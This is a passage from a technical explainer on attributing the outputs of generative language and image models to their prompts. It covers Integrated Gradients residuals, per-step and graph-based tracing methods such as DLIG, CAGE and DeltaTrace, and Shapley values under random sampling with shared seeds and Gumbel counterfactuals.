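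| Points on the path | Median residual, routing recomputed | Median residual, routing frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 56% | not stated |
| 50 | 121% | 37% |
| 200 | 47% | 17% |

Freezing the routing lowered the residual on all 60 questions at 50 points and on 57 of them at 200. Since nothing else differed between the runs, changes in routing must cause much of the gap. Nguyen also ruled out a simple programming error by running the code on a linear model, where it matched the exact attributions to within a relative error of $10^{-5}$.

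Jumps alone would leave a residual that settles at a fixed level as points are added. The residual instead swung from 56 to 121 to 47 per cent, which suggests that the gradients are also rough. Nguyen again found large, unstable residuals in pilot runs on Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and Mixtral-8x7B. Freezing the routing changed them substantially but did not bring them to a low, stable level. In some other mixture-of-experts designs, the residual was stable when the router chose afresh and almost zero when the routing was frozen, as expected if jumps were the only cause.

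Even with frozen routing, the 17 per cent error is far above the 5 per cent or less that *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* led users to expect with 20 to 300 points. Nguyen placed the points at the right end of each interval, which is less accurate than using midpoints. But once the path is fine enough, the error from this choice should fall to about a quarter when the number of points quadruples, and the residual fell only by about half. Steep gradients near the zero baseline, like those that *Jacobian Scopes* plotted for LLaMA, may be one reason. Rounding may be another, since Nguyen ran the model in bfloat16, which has only two to three significant digits.

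Freezing the router's choice of experts also changes what the attribution measures. At the baseline, the frozen model passes zero vectors through experts that the router chose for real words. The attribution therefore measures each word's effect on the output with those experts fixed, and leaves out any effect the word had by changing which experts were chosen.

Nguyen ran a similar test on Steerling-8B, the masked diffusion model from Guide Labs, where Nguyen also works. The attribution replays the order in which the model unmasked the text, so this order cannot change along the path. The residuals were as follows, in per cent:

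| Points | 1 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 97 | 88 | 47 | 26 | 18 | – | – | – |
| Instruct model | 128 | 72 | 74 | 27 | 21 | 24 | 15 | 13 |

The residual generally falls as points are added, but slowly. It is still 18 per cent at 256 points for the Base model and 13 per cent at 2,048 points for the Instruct model, so a developer who needs the attributions to add up would have to use well over the usual 300 points.

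This is weak evidence that masked diffusion itself suits Integrated Gradients better. Steerling and OLMoE also differ in architecture, size and training data, so Nguyen compares only the shapes of the curves. An autoregressive model without expert routing would have been a closer comparison because, like Steerling, it has no routing jumps when the program re-scores a fixed answer.

Nguyen also departed from the setup Guide Labs recommends by using zero vectors as the baseline, whereas Madsen and colleagues start from the mask token's vector. Repeating the Steerling runs from that vector would show how much of the remaining residual comes from the zero baseline.

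## Attributing each step separately and combining the results

A developer can avoid backpropagating through a whole generation by explaining one step at a time. The program records the run, picks a step, and holds fixed the unfinished image or text that the step starts from. It then attributes that step's score to the prompt, repeats this for other steps, and adds or averages the results. Some heat maps for image generators combine denoising steps this way.

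Explaining all 50 denoising steps separately takes as many forward passes as the end-to-end method, but the program only needs memory for one step at a time and can process the steps in parallel. This approach also avoids a long product of Jacobians, which can vanish or explode.

### What a fixed state leaves out

Each step's attributions satisfy completeness for that step, but summing them across steps doesn't give the prompt's total effect. In the one-number image example, the starting noise is 4 and two denoising steps each compute $x_{t-1} = 0.5\,x_t + c$. The prompt sets $c$ to 1 and the null prompt sets it to 0.

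| | Starting noise | After the first step | Finished image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt in both steps | 4 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Null prompt in the second step only | 4 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Null prompt in both steps | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The prompt raises the finished image by 1.5. Attributing the second step alone holds the intermediate image at 3 and gives the prompt only 1. This misses 0.5 because the intermediate image would have been 2 without the prompt. Adding the first step's attribution of 1 gives a total of 2, which is too high because the second step halves the first step's contribution. Blocking the gradient between steps causes the same error.

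To put this generally, let $s(x, c)$ be the score that the last step produces from state $x$ and prompt $c$. Let $x_c$ be the state that earlier steps produced with the prompt and $x_\varnothing$ the state they would have produced without it. Then

$$s(x_c, c) - s(x_\varnothing, \varnothing) = \big[s(x_c, c) - s(x_c, \varnothing)\big] + \big[s(x_c, \varnothing) - s(x_\varnothing, \varnothing)\big]$$

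A per-step attribution divides up only the first bracket. The second bracket is the prompt's influence through earlier steps, and it can be most of the total. Once a hat has formed in the early steps, removing "hat" from the prompt for the last few steps may change almost nothing.

Sampled text has the same gap, as in the summary that got the weekday wrong. Suppose a model writes an intermediate word, A or B, and then answers yes or no. One prompt word raises the probability of A from 0.1 to 0.9. The model answers "yes" with probability 0.8 after A and 0.2 after B, whatever the prompt. If the program holds A fixed, the prompt word gets no credit for "yes", even though it raises the overall probability of "yes" from 0.26 to 0.74. The rise of 0.48 is the change in the probability of A (0.8) times the difference that A makes to the answer (0.6). Calculating that difference requires the probability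 of "yes" after B, which a recording in which the model wrote A doesn't contain.

An important exception is a fixed answer, where per-token attributions of log-probability add up to the change in the whole answer's log-probability, so their sum answers the re-scoring question exactly. If the user asks only about the last sentence, the sum covers only that sentence's tokens.

### Diffusion Layer Integrated Gradients

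Aswal and Hudelot (2026), in *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models*, apply the per-step approach to masked diffusion. Their method, Diffusion Layer Integrated Gradients (DLIG), runs Integrated Gradients on the activations of one layer at one denoising step. The score at step $t$ is

$$F_t = \sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i \log p_t(y_i)$$

where $p_t(y_i)$ is the probability that the model gives to target token $y_i$ at its position, and $m_i$ is 1 for positions that count and 0 for the rest. By default, the targets are the tokens the model has already revealed. The user can instead supply a fixed text.

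For the baseline, the program masks the whole prompt $C$ and keeps the partly generated text $X_t$ as it is. Masked training makes this a more natural form of absence than zero vectors. Let $a$ be the activations of layer $\ell$ with the real prompt and $a'$ the activations with the masked prompt. The attribution for position $i$ and activation dimension $j$ is

$$\mathrm{DLIG}_t^{(\ell)}[i,j] = (a - a')_{ij} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F_t}{\partial a_{ij}}\big(a' + \alpha(a - a')\big)\, d\alpha$$

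and a token's attribution is the sum over the dimensions at its position. Because this is ordinary Integrated Gradients on the layers above $\ell$, completeness holds:

$$\sum_{i,j} \mathrm{DLIG}_t^{(\ell)}[i,j] = F_t(X_t, C) - F_t(X_t, \varnothing)$$

Here $\varnothing$ stands for the masked prompt. $X_t$ is the same in both terms, so the identity covers only the first bracket above. Aswal and Hudelot claim the correspondence with Integrated Gradients only for a single layer and step. Adding attributions across layers would count the same difference once per layer, and adding them across steps would count a revealed token again at every later step.

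The sum also includes the generated positions. Attention carries information from the prompt to those positions, so their activations after a layer differ between $a$ and $a'$ and receive part of the attribution. The prompt tokens' shares therefore don't have to add up to the score difference. In deeper layers, more of the prompt's information may be at the generated positions, so a fall in the prompt tokens' attribution doesn't necessarily mean that the model relies less on the prompt.

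Another weakness of the default score is that the tokens it scores are already visible in $X_t$. Masked diffusion models learn to predict hidden tokens, so how well a model reproduces a visible token may be weak evidence of why it chose that token. Scoring each token just before the model reveals it would measure that choice more directly.

### Three tests on a small model

Aswal and Hudelot tested DLIG on DiffuGPT-M, a 24-layer masked diffusion model adapted from GPT-2, with 355 million parameters. They used 64 denoising steps, numbered from the start of generation, and 12 points on the path.

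In one task, the model decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. It says "Yes" too often, getting 90.8 per cent of the same-meaning pairs right but only 36.4 per cent of the others. With DLIG, the average layer, weighted by attribution, was 7.02 for "Yes" and 7.01 for "No", which gave no support to the idea that the two answers draw on the prompt at different depths. The model's output probabilities, rather than DLIG, showed that it settled on "Yes" earlier than on "No".

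In this task, 22.3 per cent of the steps carried no attribution mass and had to be left out, because the model had not yet revealed any token to score. The share was 93 per cent at step 1, 9.6 per cent at step 31 and zero from step 59. Under the default score, DLIG therefore usually gives no attribution for the early steps, before the model has revealed its answer.

The second task consists of logic puzzles built from invented facts such as "Every yerpus is a zumpus". The model writes a chain of facts and then picks one of two options. Here the score was the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the wrong one. In the 286 cases where the model succeeded, the share of positive credit that went to facts on the correct chain was 15 percentage points higher than their share of the fact tokens. In the 69 cases where it failed, the gap was 13.8 points, which was not significantly different.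 Aswal and Hudelot conclude that the model finds the right facts even when it fails, and that its errors come from how it uses them.

Holding the state fixed at each step weakens this conclusion. If an irrelevant fact leads the model to write a false link early on, that link is part of the fixed text at every later step, so the attributions for those steps omit the harm the fact caused through the link.

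The third task was to fill in the middle sentence of 1,000 five-sentence stories. Attribution was highest next to the gap and slightly stronger on the left. Stories with more attribution on the surrounding sentences tended to have better infills, measured by word overlap with the original sentence, but only late in denoising. This link is weak, because when Aswal and Hudelot split the stories into better and worse infills, the two halves did not differ significantly in attribution at any step. With the original sentence as a fixed target, the correlation was 0.19 to 0.24 at every step, which they explain by good infills being closer to that target.

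The paper also reports a completeness check at 72 combinations of layer and step, all from a single 12-step run. With 1,000 points on the path, the largest relative error was 0.8 per cent, but the analyses used only 12 points. The paper gives the error as inversely proportional to the number of points. If that holds down to 12 points, the largest error would be about 66 per cent. The accuracy of the actual analyses is unknown because the reported measurements start at 200 points.

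### Following credit through generated tokens

For autoregressive text, one way to recover the missing influence is to attribute each generated token to all the tokens before it, including generated ones, and then trace those attributions back to the prompt. Walker and Ewetz (2025) call their version CAGE (Context Attribution via Graph Explanations) in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*. It works with any attribution method that can explain a single token, such as Integrated Gradients.

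Let $T_{ij}$ be the attribution of token $i$ to an earlier token $j$. CAGE sets negative values to zero and divides each row by its total:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\max(T_{ij}, 0)}{\sum_k \max(T_{ik}, 0)}$$

It then multiplies these shares along every path from a generated token back to the prompt, and adds up the paths:

$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

The series ends because tokens can only influence later tokens. To explain a whole sentence, CAGE adds the rows of $Y$ for that sentence's tokens.

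Suppose a prompt has two words, and the model generates two tokens, with these invented attributions:

| | Prompt word 1 | Prompt word 2 | Generated token 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1, original attributions | 3 | 1 | – |
| Token 1, shares | 0.75 | 0.25 | – |
| Token 2, original attributions | 1 | −2 | 3 |
| Token 2, shares | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Token 2, traced to the prompt | 0.81 | 0.19 | – |

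Prompt word 1 gets 0.25 directly and 0.75 × 0.75 through token 1. Prompt word 2 lowers the score of token 2 by 2 when token 1 stays fixed. CAGE sets this negative value to zero, so only the path through token 1 remains and prompt word 2 gets a positive share.

Normalising also removes completeness. The original attributions of token 2 add up to 2, the change in its score, but CAGE's shares add up to 1 whatever the change. A token that depends only weakly on the prompt therefore passes on as much credit as one that depends on it heavily. The products also don't give the total effect. In the example with A and B, the prompt word's effect was a change in probability times the difference between two continuations, and CAGE's products include neither quantity. Walker and Ewetz describe the graph as a structured abstraction for tracing influence, not a direct reading of the model's computation.

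They justify the normalisation by its stability. If negative values are kept, they flip sign repeatedly along a path, and without dividing by the row totals the numbers can explode. Their ablation gives this mixed support. It uses a deletion test that removes prompt sentences in order of attribution and measures how much of the output's probability remains, so lower scores are better. For Qwen3-8B with sentence masking as the underlying method, the full version scored 0.186, against 0.212 without the division and 0.214 when the original signed values were also kept. With a mixture of attention and Integrated Gradients, however, dropping the division improved the score slightly, from 0.351 to 0.346.

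The main baseline was the common practice of adding up each output token's direct attributions to the prompt. Across four Llama and Qwen models, three datasets and five underlying methods, CAGE did better in all 120 deletion comparisons, with average improvements of 11 to 16 per cent. On maths problems padded with irrelevant sentences, it also covered the relevant sentences better in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40 per cent on average. With Integrated Gradients, coverage rose from 0.551 to 0.635 on the 3-billion-parameter Llama model but fell slightly on both 8-billion-parameter models. The coverage measure favours evenly spread attribution, since a relevant sentence counts only if its share is between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share.

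### When a fixed response needs tracing

A prompt can influence later words by changing which words the model writes before them. Even when those earlier words stay the same, the prompt can change the vectors the model computes for them, which the model then uses through attention to predict later words. Fixing the response blocks only the influence through word choice. If a program masks a passage and re-scores the original response, the vectors at every later position still change, so the result includes the influence through those vectors.

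An attention link between two tokens doesn't include influence that passes through other tokens, so methods that start from attention need to follow several links even when the response is fixed. *Tracing the Evidence* does this in VTRACE, its method for models that read images and text. VTRACE measures how well the vector that one token sends to another through attention agrees with the receiving token's update, and keeps only the positive part. It then adds up all the paths with a formula like CAGE's, but divides by the largest link instead of each row's total and weights paths by their length.

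In one example, the answer to a question depended on an officer's cap in a photograph. The cap ranked 164th among 176 image patches by direct links, 51st by the strongest path, and 2nd by all paths together. Leaving out the indirect paths worsened the average deletion score from 0.187 to 0.273 when VTRACE ranked image and text together. Finally, VTRACE rescales the image scores so that the ratio of image to text credit matches the Shapley split. Its scores are a ranking, and their sum doesn't equal the change in log-probability.

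Two other attention-based methods from 2026 follow fewer routes or prune them. FlashTrace, by Pan and colleagues, moves credit back through generated tokens for a limited number of hops. FlowTracer, introduced in *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026), filters attention into a network in which the flow entering a token equals the flow leaving it. It needs a clearly marked answer, so it doesn't yet handle open-ended text, and very long contexts may make its graph noisier.

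Wang and colleagues, who study written reasoning, point out a different problem with removing one segment at a time. Deleting an early segment rarely changes the answer if the later text still contains its result. They use Integrated Gradients instead, arguing that it captures indirect influence. It also shares credit between segments that duplicate each other. For example, either input alone is enough in $f = x_1 + x_2 - x_1 x_2$, so when both are 1, removing one changes nothing, while Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives each input 1/2. But like deletion, Integrated Gradients keeps the later text fixed, so it can't show what the model would have written without the early segment.

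### Tracing a conversation

An AI agent's final message often rests on its own summaries of earlier messages and tool results. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) gives the example of an airline agent that promises a full refund from travel insurance. Single-pass attribution traced the promise to the message confirming the cancellation, which doesn't mention insurance. The paper's method selects up to three earlier messages, attributes each in turn, and continues until it reaches the user or the system prompt, with a limit of eight hops. This led back to the passenger's health reason and the record of the booking.

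On their benchmark, single-pass attribution found 11 to 38 per cent of the original sources, while tracing found 82 to 94 per cent. Language models drew up the reference graphs, and people reviewed a sample. The graphs record where information came from, not what would have changed without it. For example, if the user gave the same booking number twice, removing one copy might not change the promise.

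### Contributions that do add up

Each of these methods loses the signs or the totals when tracing over multiple hops. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu et al., 2026) keeps both for a fixed response. It scores the response twice, once with the real context and once with every context token replaced by the end-of-text marker. It then works backwards through the network as a gradient computation does, but at each operation it uses the slope between the two runs instead of the slope at the real input. In the saturated example $\min(x, 1)$, with $x$ going from 0 to 2, this slope is 1/2. Multiplying it by the change of 2 gives the correct attribution of 1.

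When two inputs multiply, the method splits their joint effect equally. The contributions then add up exactly to the change in the response's log-probability, and computing them takes two forward passes and one backward pass. However, the split can depend on how the same function is implemented. For $x_1 x_2^2$, with both inputs going from 0 to 1, squaring $x_2$ first gives each input 1/2, while multiplying $x_1$ by $x_2$ twice gives 1/4 to $x_1$ and 3/4 to $x_2$. Integrated Gradients gives 1/3 to $x_1$ and 2/3 to $x_2$ for both implementations.

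On Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace had the best deletion score of seven methods on 10 of 13 tasks. On maths problems it scored 0.232, against 0.349 for FlashTrace (lower is better), in about the same computing time. FlashTrace was better on the three tasks that ask for several facts at once. The test suits DeltaTrace because both re-score the full response and replace tokens with the end-of-text marker. Even so, the result suggests that attributing a fixed response doesn't require explicit token-to-token tracing if the method already accounts for the hidden influence.

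Like re-scoring, DeltaTrace leaves out the influence through word choice. An image generator with a fixed seed makes no word choices, and the proof that the contributions add up applies to any chain of calculations on real numbers without loops, so the same idea should work across denoising steps. In the two-step example, the second step's slope with respect to the intermediate image is 0.5, so the prompt gets 1 directly and 0.5 × 1 through the first step, for the correct total of 1.5. For a real image, the program would generate once with the prompt and once without it, then make one backward pass through all the steps. Integrated Gradients with 50 points needs 50 backward passes. Liang and colleagues tested only language models, so it is unknown how well such attributions would work for images.

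## Random outputs and the value of a coalition

DeltaTrace and the other re-scoring methods keep the original response fixed, so every coalition of prompt words has one exact score. Including the influence of word choice requires the model to write a new answer for each coalition. If the model samples its tokens, the same coalition gets a different score on each run, but the Shapley formula needs a single number for each coalition.

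*Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) writes such a score as $V(S, U)$, where $S$ is the coalition and $U$ stands for all the random draws. For any fixed $U$, this is an ordinary value function. A program can therefore compute Shapley values for three different games:

- the expected game, $\bar v(S) = \mathbb{E}_U[V(S, U)]$, which averages each coalition's score over all seeds
- the fixed-seed game, $v_u(S) = V(S, u)$, which uses the same random draws $u$ for every coalition
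- the random-payoff game, which keeps $V(S, U)$ as a random variable, so that the attributions are random variables too

The toy model that writes either "noir" or "blanc" shows how they differ. Its probability of writing "noir" is 0.12 with an empty prompt, 0.27 with "dog" alone, 0.73 with "black" alone and 0.88 with both words. The score is 1 for "noir" and 0 for "blanc", so these probabilities are the coalition values of the expected game. In that game, the Shapley values are 0.61 for "black" and 0.15 for "dog".

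For the fixed-seed game, the program draws one random number between 0 and 1 and writes "noir" if that number is below the probability of "noir". (With only two tokens, this is equivalent to adding Gumbel noise to the logits.) Depending on the number, the game takes one of five forms:

| Share of seeds | Prompts that lead to "noir" | "black" | "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | All four | 0 | 0 |
| 15% | All except the empty prompt | 1/2 | 1/2 |
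| 46% | Those that contain "black" | 1 | 0 |
| 15% | Only the full prompt | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 12% | None | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.61 | 0.15 |

The averages match the Shapley values of the expected game because Shapley values are linear in the game. But "black" does not have a value of 0.61 for any single seed. A developer rewriting a prompt for future use needs the expected game, while a user complaining about one particular answer is asking about the seed that produced it.

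### What llmSHAP guarantees

Naudot and colleagues compare four ways of computing attributions from sampled answers. The standard variant calls the model again each time a coalition appears in the formula. The cached variant stores the first result for each coalition and reuses it. The sliding-window variant computes Shapley values among a few neighbouring features at a time, keeping all the others present, and averages over the windows. Leave-one-out removes each feature from the full prompt once.

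| Variant | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with fresh calls | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cached | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sliding window | No | No | Yes |
| Leave-one-out | No | Yes | Yes |

Leave-one-out fails efficiency even without randomness. In the product example $x_1 x_2$, its attributions add up to 2 instead of 1.

For the sliding window, Naudot and colleagues use a game with players a, b, c and d. The pairs ab and bc are worth 1, the full group is worth 2, and every other coalition is worth 0. With windows of two players, their algorithm gives 1, 1, 0.75 and 0.5, which add up to 3.25 instead of 2. Players a and c are interchangeable in this game but get different shares. (The paper prints 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, which leave out the features outside the window, but its conclusion still holds.)

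The "Yes" entries for symmetry and null player are weaker guarantees than they appear, because Naudot and colleagues state both properties as conditionals. For null player, a feature gets zero if the observed scores are the same with and without it in every coalition. A feature that has no effect will often fail this condition by chance. Suppose adding "please" to a prompt doesn't change any probability, and the model writes "noir" half the time either way. Two separate draws then differ half the time, and "please" appears to have changed the answer. Caching doesn't prevent this, because the prompts with and without "please" are different coalitions with separate draws. Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Probabilistic Models with Distributional Values*, use the same kind of case to argue that all coalitions should use the same random numbers.

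Naudot and colleagues also tested gpt-4.1-mini at a temperature of 0.2. Each prompt listed a patient's symptoms, taken from a public dataset, and asked which disease was most likely. The 4 to 10 symptoms in each prompt were the players, and the score was the embedding similarity between the new answer and the original one. The researchers treated the standard variant's attributions as the gold standard and measured how closely the others agreed. As the number of symptoms varied, the cached variant's agreement was the most consistent, leave-one-out's fluctuated most, and that of a sliding window of three symptoms fell in between. The researchers repeated the comparison at a temperature of 0 with a fixed seed.

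This is a mild test of randomness, because outputs vary little at a temperature of 0.2. The gold standard is also a noisy estimate, so any disagreement with it combines the errors of both methods. An average over many runs would have been a better reference. The results don't include how far the attributions missed the required total, which is the failure the theory predicts.

### Averaging and reusing scores

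Naudot and colleagues conclude that sampling the model repeatedly for each coalition makes the attributions more stable but does not restore efficiency. The claim about efficiency is true only if the program draws a new sample each time the coalition appears in the formula.

In the toy example, the score for each word alone enters both shares, with opposite signs. Let $a$ and $a'$ be the two draws for "black" alone, and $b$ and $b'$ those for "dog" alone. If the program scores the full and empty prompts only once, the shares add up to

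$$v(N) - v(\varnothing) + \tfrac12 (a - a') + \tfrac12 (b - b')$$

The last two terms are the completeness residual. Its mean is zero because $a$ and $a'$ come from the same distribution, as do $b$ and $b'$. In this example, its standard deviation is 0.44 with one draw per call and 0.044 when each call averages 100 draws.

If the program instead computes one average for each coalition and uses it in both places, then $a = a'$ and $b = b'$, and the shares add up exactly. The average can still be inaccurate, but every share uses the same one. The llmSHAP definitions allow this, because a call can return the average of several draws and the cache stores whatever the call returns. Pooling the two sets of 100 draws also gives each coalition an average over 200 without requiring more draws.

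Caching a single draw also gives an exact sum, but the attributions then describe only the outputs that happened to be drawn. In the toy example, "dog" gets more credit than "black" whenever the single draw for "dog" alone is "noir" and the draw for "black" alone is "blanc". This happens 7 per cent of the time, although "black" has four times as much influence in the expected game. Naudot and colleagues warn that caching can make a system look less random than it is.

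### Sharing random numbers

Every Shapley value is built from differences between coalitions, and sharing random numbers can make these differences less noisy. If two scores $A$ and $B$ each have variance $\sigma^2$ and their correlation is $\rho$, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(A - B) = 2\sigma^2 (1 - \rho)$$

Suppose a model writes "noir" with probability 0.6 when a certain word is in the prompt and 0.4 when it is not. Each score has a variance of 0.24. Separate draws are uncorrelated, so the difference between two of them has a variance of 0.48. If the program uses one random number for both prompts, as in the toy example, the correlation is 2/3 and the variance of the difference falls to 0.16, so a third as many runs give the same precision.

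Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, tested the idea by comparing pairs of models. They had Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters answer multiple-choice questions in computer science. When the two models shared random numbers, the researchers needed 40 per cent fewer samples to estimate the difference in accuracy to within about 0.034. The reduction reached 75 per cent for very similar models and almost disappeared for very different ones.

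They did not test one model on different prompts, but a similar pattern seems likely. In the toy example, sharing reduces the samples needed to measure the effect of "dog" in the full prompt by 58 per cent. For "black", which changes the probability of "noir" much more, the reduction is only 21 per cent. This pattern is useful because small effects need the most samples.

When the program regenerates a whole answer, it can reuse the same random numbers by resetting the seed before each run. If it keeps the beginning of an answer and regenerates the rest, resetting the seed gives each later token the wrong random numbers. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, therefore store the state of the random number generator at every token. In PyTorch this takes 16 integers per token, whereas storing the random numbers themselves would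 take one for every entry in the vocabulary.

They demonstrated the method on a short story that Llama 3 wrote about a Captain Lyra and her "trusty ship". When they deleted "trusty" from the first sentence and regenerated the rest with the same random numbers, only the last few words changed. When they instead renamed the captain Maeve, the story began the same way but ended differently, with a lost lover returning. They changed the model's own words, but the effect of a word in the user's prompt could be measured in the same way.

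### How the sampler affects an attribution

Programs can turn random numbers into tokens in several ways, which can pair the outputs of two prompts differently. One common method, inverse transform sampling, divides the interval from 0 to 1 into one stretch per token, each as long as that token's probability. It then draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose stretch contains it. The program may keep the tokens in a fixed order, or it may sort them by probability, which is convenient for top-p sampling.

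Consider again the word that raises the probability of "noir" from 0.4 to 0.6, and suppose the random number is 0.3. With "noir" always first in line, the model writes "noir" for both prompts, so the word gets an attribution of 0. With the likelier token first, "blanc" comes first when the word is absent, and the model writes "blanc" without the word and "noir" with it. The attribution is now 1, although the model, the prompts and the random number are the same. Over all seeds, the methods compare as follows:

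| Random numbers | Word changes "blanc" to "noir" | Word changes "noir" to "blanc" | Average attribution | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate for each prompt | 36% | 16% | 0.2 | 0.48 |
| Shared, fixed token order | 20% | 0% | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Shared, likeliest token first | 60% | 40% | 0.2 | 0.96 |

The average attribution is the same in every row because it depends only on the two probabilities. A single-run attribution also depends on the pairing. Sharing random numbers can even increase the variance. With the likeliest token first, the correlation is −1 and the variance is twice as high as with separate random numbers.

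Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) make the general point in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* that the sampling mechanism doesn't matter for questions about a model's distribution of outputs, but does determine what a particular text would have been after a change. Knowing all the probabilities before and after the change isn't enough to determine that text.

Ravfogel et al. and Chatzi et al. both choose the Gumbel method. One argument for it is counterfactual stability, which loosely means that the sampler switches from the original token to another only if the prompt change raised the other token's probability relative to the original's. If the probability of "noir" rises from 0.6 to 0.7 and that of "blanc" falls from 0.4 to 0.3, a run that produced "noir" will produce it again. Sorting by probability violates this property, and the Gumbel method can too when combined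 with top-p sampling.

Chatzi and colleagues compared reusing the random numbers with drawing new ones on 2,000 questions put to Llama 3 8B. They replaced one token in each answer, regenerated the rest, and counted the edits needed to turn the new text into the original. Reusing the random numbers kept the texts more similar, both with the Gumbel method and with inverse transform sampling in a fixed token order. The Gumbel texts stayed closer to the originals than the inverse transform texts did.

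Greater similarity doesn't make the Gumbel method correct for a system that uses another sampler. Researchers have to assume a mechanism that links random events to outcomes in physical or social systems, because nobody can observe it there, but in a language model the mechanism is in the code. A developer who wants to explain a recorded run should therefore use the sampler that produced it. This will often mean using the Gumbel method, because PyTorch's default sampler is a version of it, according to Corvelo Benz and colleagues. The attribution then explains the sampling software as well as the network, so two services that run the same network can correctly report different attributions for the same answer.

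DDIM and a stochastic sampler turn the same starting noise into different images, so an attribution computed with a fixed seed for one sampler may not hold for the other.

### When nobody recorded the seed

A user may have an answer but not the random numbers behind it, so Ravfogel and colleagues infer them from the text. At each position, they draw Gumbel noise on the condition that the observed token has the highest sum of log-probability and noise. They then use this noise to generate the text that a modified model would have written. The same method can generate answers to a modified prompt if the program can access the model's token probabilities.

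In the toy example, this means averaging only over the seeds that give "noir" for the full prompt. The attributions rise from 0.61 to 0.69 for "black" and from 0.15 to 0.17 for "dog". They add up to 0.86, because 14 per cent of these seeds would have given "noir" even without a prompt.

The inferred noise makes the original token more likely. When the prompt contains only "dog", the model writes "noir" with probability 0.27 across all seeds, but with probability 0.31 among the seeds that gave "noir" for the full prompt. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that the Gumbel method always raises the probability of the observed token. This increase is appropriate when explaining this particular answer, because the answer is evidence about the random numbers, but it would bias an estimate of the prompt's usual effect.

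### Attributions as random variables

An average attribution doesn't show how much the credit varies between runs. In *Explaining the Uncertain*, Chau, Muandet and Sejdinovic (2023) apply the Shapley formula directly to random payoffs, which gives each player a random variable they call a stochastic Shapley value. They prove that it is the only allocation that satisfies symmetry, efficiency and linearity for the random variables themselves, not just for their averages. The theorem requires a constant payoff for the empty coalition, but the score of a sampled reply to an empty prompt varies between runs. Subtracting each run's empty-prompt score from all the scores in that run makes this payoff zero without changing any attribution.

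With shared seeds, the stochastic Shapley values of the toy example are the rows of the five-row table. "Black" gets a value of 1 in 46 per cent of runs, 1/2 in 30 per cent and 0 in the rest, with a mean of 0.61 and a standard deviation of 0.40. The standard deviation for "dog" is 0.23.

The spread of an attribution is different from the Shapley value of a game that scores each coalition by the variance of its output. In the toy example, the output is equally variable with the empty prompt and the full one, and this game gives both words zero. Chau and colleagues show that the variance of an attribution depends on the covariances between all the coalition scores.

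These covariances also limit how much shared seeds reduce noise. With a separate random number for each coalition, both attributions have a standard deviation of 0.39. Sharing one number across coalitions lowers this to 0.23 for "dog" but raises it slightly for "black", to 0.40. Each attribution averages two differences, one with the other word present and one without it. Sharing makes each difference less noisy, but for "black" it also makes the two differences positively correlated, so averaging them removes less noise.

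Chau and colleagues derive an exact formula for the attributions of Gaussian processes, models that predict a bell curve for each output and specify how their predictions are correlated. Language models have no such formula, so we have to estimate the spread from repeated runs. Jia and Pei (2026), in *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data*, analyse this approach for data markets, where hospitals might sell random batches of patient records and be paid according to their contributions. They compute Shapley values for each set of batches, then take their mean and variance. The variance of the estimated mean equals the variance of the attribution divided by the number of games. In the toy example, 100 seeds would therefore give a standard error of 0.04 for "black".

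If the program only approximates the Shapley values within each game, the measured spread also includes the approximation error. Jia and Pei separate this error from the rest of the spread. This matters for prompts too, because the error would otherwise make the model look more erratic than it is.

Training is also random, so another training run would have produced a slightly different model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists as an open problem whether an attribution should be a distribution in that case, and what the distribution for a single feature would mean. With sampled outputs, the distribution is easier to interpret because each value comes from a run that the program can repeat.

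### Distributional values

Franceschi and colleagues go further and avoid averaging over coalitions. For each player, they draw a coalition at random according to its Shapley weight, draw the noise, and record how the output changes when the player joins. The distribution of these changes is the player's distributional value. In the toy example, adding "black" changes "blanc" to "noir" 61 per cent of the time and otherwise has no effect. Adding "dog" makes the same change 15 per cent of the time.

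Distributional values help when a word has opposite effects in different coalitions. Suppose a sentence contains two negations that cancel, so the score is 1 when exactly one of them is present and 0 otherwise. Each negation raises the score by 1 when added first and lowers it by 1 when added second, so both have a Shapley value of 0. A stochastic Shapley value is also 0 on every run. The distributional value is +1 or −1 with equal probability, which shows that adding either word always changes the score.

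Distributional values also work when the output is a category, such as the next token, rather than a number. They then give the probability that a player changes the output from one category to another. Franceschi and colleagues derive these probabilities exactly for the Gumbel method. In one experiment, GPT-2 completed sentences such as "He works as a" and "She works as a". Changing the subject from male to female changed the predicted occupation with probability 0.80, which includes a 0.29 probability of changing "pilot" to "nurse". For the larger GPT-2 XL, the overall probability was 0.46. An ordinary Shapley value for "nurse" would show that the word became more likely but not which occupation it replaced.

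The average of a distributional value is the ordinary Shapley value of the expected game. For a fixed seed, averaging each player's changes over coalitions gives Shapley values that satisfy efficiency, meaning that they add up to the total change in the output. Without this averaging, changes recorded for separately drawn coalitions need not add up to that total.

Distributional values depend on how the program turns noise into outputs, although Franceschi and colleagues claim that they do not. In the sampler table, the probability that the word changes the output is 20 per cent with a fixed token order and 100 per cent with the most likely token first. Franceschi and colleagues' argument assumes that the separate distributions of two random outputs determine the difference between them. That difference also depends on how the outputs are paired, as they recognise in their own case for sharing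 noise. A report of distributional values should therefore name the sampler.

### Open-ended answers

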